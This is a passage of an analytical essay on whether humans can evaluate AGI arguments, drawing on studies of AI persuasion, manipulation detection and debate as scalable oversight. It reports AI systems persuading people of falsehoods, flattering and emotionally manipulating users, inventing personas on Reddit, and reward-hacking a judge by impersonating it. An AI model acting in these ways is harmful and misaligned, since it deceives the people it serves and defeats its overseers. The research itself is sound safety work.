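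The claim about targeting judges comes closest to the strong thesis. If an AGI could make people believe anything, it could make them misread the calculator. But Yudkowsky's examples don't show that an AGI would have that power, and people can limit how an AGI communicates with them. McGinn's argument supports neither thesis on its own, because there could be truths no human can grasp even if people could check every plan an AGI would ever want to carry out.

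### What would count against the view

If people catch an AI system in a serious mistake, a defender of the strong thesis can say that the gap was still too small. The defender can say the same if people later catch a more capable system. Popper would have asked what observation could show the thesis to be wrong.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics run an AI company and write that others accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and argue that ideas people can test only in the first period have to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about future superintelligence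 that predicts nothing about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable." They compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies is planning to poison the office, when the cookies are consistent with the plot but aren't evidence for it.

They also doubt that AI systems will go straight from being easy to shut down to being able to take over the world. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. This expectation is reasonable for problems that show up early, but less so for an agent that behaves well until it has enough power.

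A claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Kovarik and two colleagues (2024) argue in *Extinction Risks from AI* that a model realistic enough for evaluating the risk might be too complex to analyze. Current scientific methods might then fail to detect the danger even if it is real. This is a reason for uncertainty, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky's near certainty.

He could answer that some predictions don't require knowing the details. A club player can't predict Deep Blue's every move, since anyone who could wouldn't lose to it at chess, but can still be sure of losing. The club player has the results of many earlier games to go on, though, and there is no comparable record of people trying to check a superintelligence.

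The weak thesis is easier to test because it makes a prediction about smaller gaps. Researchers could have the same judges check arguments from a series of increasingly capable AI systems. Some arguments would contain errors the researchers inserted at random, and others would contain errors the system chose to get past the judges. If the weak thesis is right, the judges should do worse on the chosen errors, and the difference should grow as the systems improve. Catching both kinds equally well across a wide range of systems would count against the thesis. A defender could reply that the systems let themselves be caught, but that would be hard to believe if they tried to win at everything else.

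Defenders of the strong thesis would need to say in advance how large a gap is large enough. They could name a level of ability at which judges would do no better than chance, and others could then look for a check that still worked at that level.

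## Can people tell a sound argument from a persuasive one?

A sound argument has true premises that support its conclusion, but an argument can persuade people without being sound. If people can tell the difference, an AGI that argues skillfully for something false will have trouble convincing them. Mercier would expect people to tell the difference fairly well, since he thinks they judge others' arguments much more carefully than their own. AI systems are now persuasive enough for researchers to test this.

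### Champion debaters against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text chat, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics, and the researchers counted only the change in agreement beyond the change in that group.

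The AI systems competed against 132 ordinary people recruited online and three groups of skilled persuaders. One group was made up of 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

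| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved listeners by about 13 points. The debaters did about one point better after coaching, which could be chance. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in the second experiment, which led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. Even the most persuasive person, one of the coached debaters, fell 4 points short of AI.

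In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

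### Thirty-seven claims

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed in the second experiment, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in how far listeners moved, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. The number of claims doesn't explain everything, since the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and did as well as the restricted AI. But it fits the results better than warmth does, because under the limits listeners' ratings of how much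 they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well their partner understood them.

A listener had little chance to check 37 claims, or about six per reply, because the chat ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes. After a little over a minute reading a reply, a listener would have had about half a minute to look up each claim, and the platform had disabled copying, so they couldn't paste it into a search engine. The restricted AI made only about two claims per reply, and listeners waited a minute and a half for each reply. They could have checked much more in that time, although nobody recorded whether they did.

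Listeners didn't notice many errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. But they were paid about £12 an hour and had no stake in the answer, so they had less reason to look things up than a member of Parliament who had to vote on the proposal.

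Knowing the subject helped only slightly. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The better-informed listeners were still members of the public, so we can infer little from this about how a tax economist would respond to an AI's arguments about tax.

It isn't clear why more claims should persuade people more. Each claim might give listeners another reason to agree, and if the claims were true, it would be sensible for them to be persuaded more. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one point that a particular listener cares about. Or listeners might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, a crude version of how Goldman's novice infers from an economist's fluent answers that the economist knows more. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and only the last would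 mean that listeners had stopped assessing the arguments.

These results are some evidence against Yudkowsky's fear that AI will exploit undiscovered weaknesses in the human mind, at least for present systems. An AI system that could exploit such a weakness might have beaten the debaters even when limited to their length and speed. The results also suggest restricting how much an AI can argue at once, and how fast, as a precaution. For example, a parliamentary committee could accept an AGI's case for a banking law only one page at a time, with a day between pages. But the committee would have to use the day to check the page, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

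### When the conclusion is false

The policy experiments measured how much people's views changed, but not whether they became more accurate. If someone's support for a proposal rises from 40 to 53, they may have learned something or made a mistake, and nobody has a set of correct answers on British policy to check against. The researchers checked the persuaders' factual claims, but a proposal can be a good idea even if its advocate gets some facts wrong.

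*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to use more information made the models more persuasive, but where they did, they also tended to make the claims less accurate. A campaign that trained a model only to persuade could therefore end up with a less truthful model without asking it to lie.

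Conspiracy theories make a better test, because most of them are false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false.

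The study has since needed correcting, but its main finding looks secure. In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. They posted corrected data in September 2026. Costello, Pennycook and Rand now count 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still find a drop of about 20 percent that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

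The AI in that study argued only for the truth, so we can't tell from the results whether people were responding to good evidence or would also have been persuaded by arguments for a falsehood.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to lie. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theories and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for them. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy.

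If listeners were as demanding as Mercier says, they should have been harder to move toward theories that were almost all false. Costello and colleagues suggest that people judge a claim by whether it looks like a fact, because they can't check it mid-conversation. The students who solved Wason's card puzzle together could check each other's claims, since everything they needed was on the cards.

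The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 11 points when told to argue against them, but raised it by only 4.6 points when told to argue for them. One reason is that it failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15 percent of those conversations, often because the facts it presented led it to argue the other side. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it kept nearly two-thirds of its usual effect. Its claims were mostly accurate, but it chose suggestive facts and left out their context.

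Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. The model without safeguards moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but only 7 percent when it argued for one. After people had heard the false case, a corrective conversation brought their belief in the theory to 5.8 points below where it had started. So people will accept a correction, which is good news for open debate, but they needed someone else to supply it. And since the AI could move people in either direction, their accepting the correction doesn't show that they recognized it as the better argument.

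People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The researchers asked some of them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models they tried. It fell by 21 points with the fourth, GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory anyway. Nobody published the posts, but the result suggests that a person can come to believe something without being ready to defend it to others.

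The largest differences were between the models. When told to raise belief in the conspiracies, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points. The people in these conversations had about the same ability to judge arguments, so whether they moved toward the truth depended mostly on how the company had built the model they talked to.

### Arguing back

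People seem less inclined to answer a bad argument from an AI system than one from another person, although Popper expected them to answer bad arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were chatting with an AI system and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to persuade each person of the opposite of their initial opinion. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

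In pilot studies, people said an AI is hard to persuade, either because it can't really hold an opinion or because someone has fixed its opinion in advance. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in trying to change its mind. That is reasonable if the aim is to persuade the AI, but trying to state an objection may also show people whether it is a good one.

These were low-stakes questions, and people may argue harder about abortion than about jogging. The label could also have affected them in other ways, such as by making them less worried about losing face if they changed their minds. Still, the finding suggests that Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments may understate AI's advantage, since the researchers didn't tell listeners when their partner was an AI system, and most people who use a chatbot know that it is one.

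Telling people what an AI is trying to do may help more than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with three groups of about 500 people each. One group saw a label saying that their partner was an AI, another saw a statement that the AI was trying to persuade them, and the third saw neither. The statement reduced persuasion. The label could have told few people anything new, since 98 percent of those who saw neither notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

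However, someone warned that a speaker wants to persuade them may resist good arguments along with bad ones. Researchers could test whether the warning makes people better judges by giving it to half the participants in an experiment like the one on conspiracy theories. If the warning only made people more stubborn, it would make the true case less persuasive by as much as the false one.

### Spotting manipulation

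In some experiments, people try to notice when an AI system is manipulating them, and most do badly. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI assistant. At set points the assistant flattered them, promoted a brand, pretended to have human feelings, slipped in something they hadn't asked for, or gave harmful guidance. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

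Flattery worked especially well. Participants flagged it 4 percent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 percent of the time. They flagged pretended feelings more often, 14 percent of the time, but still followed the advice 73 percent of the time.

These rates may make people look slightly worse than they are. The assistant improvised its wording, and human coders didn't always find the intended manipulation in what it wrote. Some participants may also have noticed a sales pitch but not thought it worth reporting. Other research points the same way as these rates, though. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them toward sponsored products, and labeling those products "Sponsored" made no significant difference. In another experiment they cite, people who correctly recognized that an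 assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

Outside help was more useful. Some participants had a second program that monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation. People without it followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, while those who got simple, immediate warnings followed 53.7 percent. However, the warnings didn't lead people to flag more messages themselves. They apparently made people more cautious but no better at detecting manipulation, so people would still have needed the program in later conversations. Requiring a written response to each warning didn't clearly help further.

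The manipulation in this experiment was also fairly crude. Flattery and brand promotion are familiar enough that a program could learn to recognize them from examples. The accurate but selective case for a conspiracy theory would be much harder for a person or a program to flag, because it need not contain any false or even pushy sentences.

### Where are the persuaded voters?

If AI is so persuasive, campaigns and governments should already be using it to change many minds. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) found very few signs of this. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending, but polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to covert social media campaigns by groups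 in Russia, China and Iran. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject had gained a real audience, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The advertisements are weak evidence about conversation, though. An AI-generated video can't answer a viewer's objections or supply six more facts when the viewer hesitates. Republicans might also have done even worse without them. A better comparison is with campaigns that used AI to hold text conversations with voters. One of them reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied at all. (The campaigns in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) used such texts to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.)

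Tadepalli's main explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from closing the door. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks getting people's attention is the hard part. An experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) supports them. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

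How many people a campaign persuades depends heavily on how many pay attention. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1,700 reply. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters. If the effect then faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where 14 percent of AI's effect was left after some months, about 50 would remain.

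Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for these studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but this is less convincing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even among people who held them deeply. In the British experiments, 48 percent of the people who opposed a proposal before talking to an AI supported it afterward, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. Automatic trust in AI can't explain the British results either, because nobody told the listeners that they were talking to one.

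*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, reaches a more cautious version of the same view. Linch counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. This is compatible with AI's victory over the debaters, because neither had to find their own listeners. Linch adds that people who give up a few pence may be harder to persuade when more money is involved.

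One of Linch's examples suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the AI's accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of users. The AI invented personal histories, posing in one case as a victim of rape and in another as a trauma counselor. So AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory, even when it makes things up. But people go to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so they are about as willing to listen as volunteers in an experiment.

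*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that in five companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, 37.4 percent of replies to a user who said goodbye were emotionally manipulative. Many of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the companion. A sixth app never did this, so the tactic is avoidable.

Most voters are protected from most persuaders, human or artificial, because they pay little attention to them. A minister who has asked an AGI whether to adopt its plan for the banks has much less of this protection, because she chose the topic, wants an answer, and will probably read all of it. Her situation is therefore closer to the experiments with willing listeners than to the midterm elections. But she has advantages those listeners lacked, such as staff who can check claims and the power to make the AGI wait.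 She could also ask a second AI system to argue against the first.

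## Do debates between AI systems help human judges find the truth?

A minister can set up an AI debate by asking a second AI system to argue against the first. The second system could point out what the first got wrong or left out, but the minister would still have to work out which was right.

To test whether debate helps people find the truth, researchers give a judge two possible answers to a question and have one debater argue for each. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the consultant's answer at random, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time.

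### A story the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates between humans. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage.

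The judges' mistakes gave some reason for optimism about more capable debaters. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill should make missed arguments rarer and obscured evidence more common. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found support for this with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates, compared with 60 percent without debates, and making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth.

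But the judges in these experiments did not have access to the text, so a debater who quoted the decisive sentence gave them information they could not have worked out by thinking carefully. The experiments show that debate can usefully bring out hidden information, but not that it helps people assess reasoning they find difficult.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and used weaker AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. But Carro and colleagues point out that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered without help. Debate can look better than consultancy simply because half the consultants argue for a false answer. The minister would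 presumably also want to know whether a debate would improve on her own judgment.

### Can you ban an airliner that doesn't exist?

Carro and colleagues therefore asked people for their beliefs both before and after a debate. Their study, published in October 2026, used 507 human judges recruited online and 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology: supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, exascale supercomputers, pictures of black holes, and planets around other stars.

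Each judge first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The judge then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the first was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The second was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. The second statement is false, but it seems more likely to someone who thinks nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft.

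Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, each writing up to 100 words per round. In this debate, one copy pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Afterward the judges chose again, except that one group answered a different question on the same general topic. Some other groups discussed the debate before giving a final answer, and others talked to a consultant instead of reading a debate.

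| Procedure | Judgments | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
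| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements were statistically significant only for debate on the same question and for the two kinds of voting.

The best evidence that debate helped comes from the judges who changed their minds. Of the 54 who began with the wrong specific answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Under consultancy, judges switched in both directions at about the same rate: 16 of 39 from wrong to right, and 18 of 41 from right to wrong. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them any more accurate.

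Still, 57.6 percent is not a high score when there are only two answers. With 92 coin tosses, you would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The judges also started from an unusually low 41.3 percent. Carro and colleagues balanced their samples so that about half the judges held the false general belief, removing people at random from the larger group where necessary. Judges who held that belief improved from 20 to 44 percent, so they were still wrong more often than right. The others improved from 62 to 70 percent. A public with a different mix of beliefs would get a different overall score. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only about nine points, which could be chance with groups this small.

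The result for related questions is weaker still. Judges who read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic were right 58.4 percent of the time, not significantly better than chance. They may have learned something general from the debate, but a larger study would have to confirm that. This matters for open debate because citizens who hear an argument about one banking rule will often have to vote on another.

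An earlier experiment found a smaller improvement on a subject people knew better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, with both groups gaining about seven points, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge abandoned the right answer about half the time.

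### Three heads

In Carro and colleagues' study, accuracy was highest when the researchers combined the answers of judges who never spoke to each other. They put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their answers as votes. They did this after collecting the data, so the voting results reuse answers from the other experiments.

There is nothing mysterious about the improvement. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority of three is right is

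0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65 percent. With 65 such judges, it would be about 95 percent. But people who read the same debate may fall for the same misleading argument, in which case extra judges help less, as with Goldman's guru and his followers.

Voting can also make verdicts less accurate. If each judge is right only 44 percent of the time, like those who began with the false general belief, a majority of 65 independent judges would be right only about one time in six. In groups of three, the confidence-weighted vote was right 44 percent of the time when most members started with that false belief and 86 percent of the time otherwise. So a jury works well when most of its members are more likely to be right than wrong, and a capable liar would look for questions on which most members are likely to be wrong.

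Weighting votes by confidence made sense because confident judges were right more often. Among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate, 75 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of the whole pool. Only about 28 percent of the pool were that confident. A government could accept confident verdicts and, if it had time, study the rest further.

Talking in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator, did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion. This is disappointing compared with the groups of students who solved Wason's card puzzle. But unlike those students, a judge who correctly believed there was a ban on supersonic flights had no way to demonstrate it and could only repeat what one of the debaters had said, because the researchers had told everyone not to look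 anything up.

### Whodunit

In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides followed the same instructions about how to argue. A debater trying to win might exploit the judges' habits of thought. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of doing this, using short detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. The judges hadn't read the story and had to decide from the debate alone.

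The techniques were:

- Anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's attention on information the judge saw early.
- Verbosity, which makes the case longer and adds another supporting reason.
- Fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalization.
- Jargon, which makes the case sound technical or legal without adding substance.

The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use one technique and left the other side's unchanged. They did this for each side in turn and made two versions each time, which gave 64 manipulated debates and 68 in all. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for picking the real culprit.

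Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a technique as

Δ = ½ [P(A wins | A uses it) − P(A wins | B uses it)]

where A is the first speaker and B the second. Across all four techniques, Δ was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A debater who would otherwise win half the time would therefore win about 59 percent of the time by using one of the techniques, and about 41 percent if the opponent used it instead. The advantage went to whichever side used the technique, whether or not its suspect was guilty.

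The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the techniques work as a package, but not which of them work individually.

The researchers also tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if it moved at least one judge toward the manipulated side and none away, and otherwise they generated it again. Ordinary rhetoric might therefore have less effect. But a company that trained an AI system to win debates would also select for whatever worked, with many more attempts.

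In each of these debates, only one side used a technique. If two copies of the same system debated, as Irving and colleagues proposed, both would presumably use whatever worked, and some of the advantage might cancel out. The judge might then face two long, technical speeches instead of one. This experiment doesn't show whether judges would be as accurate in that case as they were with two plain speeches.

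Only 30 percent of judges correctly said which side was using the manipulation. Those judges favored that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. Among the judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but the judges who focused on it may simply have been better reasoners.

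Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain this gap, which would make it a larger bias than the one the researchers set out to study, but the stories themselves may also explain it. The honest side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. With AI judges, the order effect seems to reverse. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used questions without agreed answers and found that an AI judge favored whoever spoke second. It also found that models were more persuasive when defending what they already believed, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder.

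### Should an AI system be the judge?

If human judges are easily swayed, an AI judge might do better. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the people in their study and had it judge the debates. It was right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters had access to its persona and 77.3 percent when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8 percent.

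Carro and colleagues found much less encouraging results for AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent, which is no better than guessing.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how AI judges compare with people and the other is about how much a debate helped the judge. Even in Carro and colleagues' study, the proprietary models that nobody had instructed to hold a belief ended up far more accurate than the human judges. These models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also had reference sources, so they could give a judge new information.

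The two teams also gave their judges beliefs in different ways. One used personas, and a persona with skeptical views about vaccines can still evaluate a specific claim about masks. Carro and colleagues told some judges to adopt a false belief that bore directly on the question, and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Under those instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. It may have been following the instruction to adopt the false belief rather than failing to see which side was right.

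None of this explains why a persona made GPT-4o nine points more accurate. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the judge, so its 78.5 percent score doesn't measure how well a weaker system would judge a stronger one.

When AI judges on a panel are all copies of one model, discussion can make them abandon right answers more often than wrong ones, and human juries may have the same problem. In panels of seven copies, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time during discussion, but a wrong answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 percent of the time, and discussion made the panel more accurate. A mixed panel is therefore probably safer, though we can't tell from this study how much of the difference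 came from mixing models and how much from mixing personas.

### A critic worth listening to

An AI judge also has to use the critic well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second model said whether it agreed with the answer and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Neither debater had to defend an assigned answer, and the judge could see the whole problem.

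Adding Bob helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. The gain came mainly from accepting fewer wrong answers. Bob was better than the judge at recognizing mistakes in these pairings, and the judge checked what he said. In the other two pairings, Bob was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking. When only Alice spoke, one judge did its own checking in at least 67 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. Once Bob had spoken too, that fell to no more than 31 percent, and the judge summarized his opinion as testimony instead.

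This would be a serious problem in human judges, who could easily feel that two experts had done the checking for them. Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, so their results don't show how often this happens in people. Researchers could find out by giving people a calculator or a search engine and recording whether they use it less when a critic is present.

Bob's first objection produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this holds for people, a parliament could ask for one good critique of a banking law and spend the rest of its time checking that critique.

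### When the debaters practice on the judge

The debaters in most of these experiments had instructions to win but no training in how to beat their judge. AI safety via debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, is a method of training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to find that training models to win debates made the judge's verdicts more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether an opponent would also stop a model from learning to fool its judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge decides what to reward.)

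Researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model, acting as the judge, accepted its answers. They knew the right answers but did not use them in this training. With no opponent, the model at first got more problems right. Then it got fewer right while the judge accepted more of its answers. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, it was doing this about 90 percent of the time.

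When Bob criticized each solution and earned a reward for defeating it, these tricks didn't take over. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob, and fell much less afterward. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and training without Bob.

But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right, so the researchers had to limit him to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice answer him made the judge more reliable. The researchers also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side was right, but he improved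 only slowly.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless someone restricts the players. Their judge was an AI model that never changed, so Bob could practice on it without limit. People are slower and more expensive to practice on, and they may learn from being fooled. But an AI system could practice on a model of human judges and then debate real ones. Liu and colleagues' results suggest it would find something to exploit. Verbosity, which helped Bob so much, had the largest estimated effect on people.

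### How wide was the gap?

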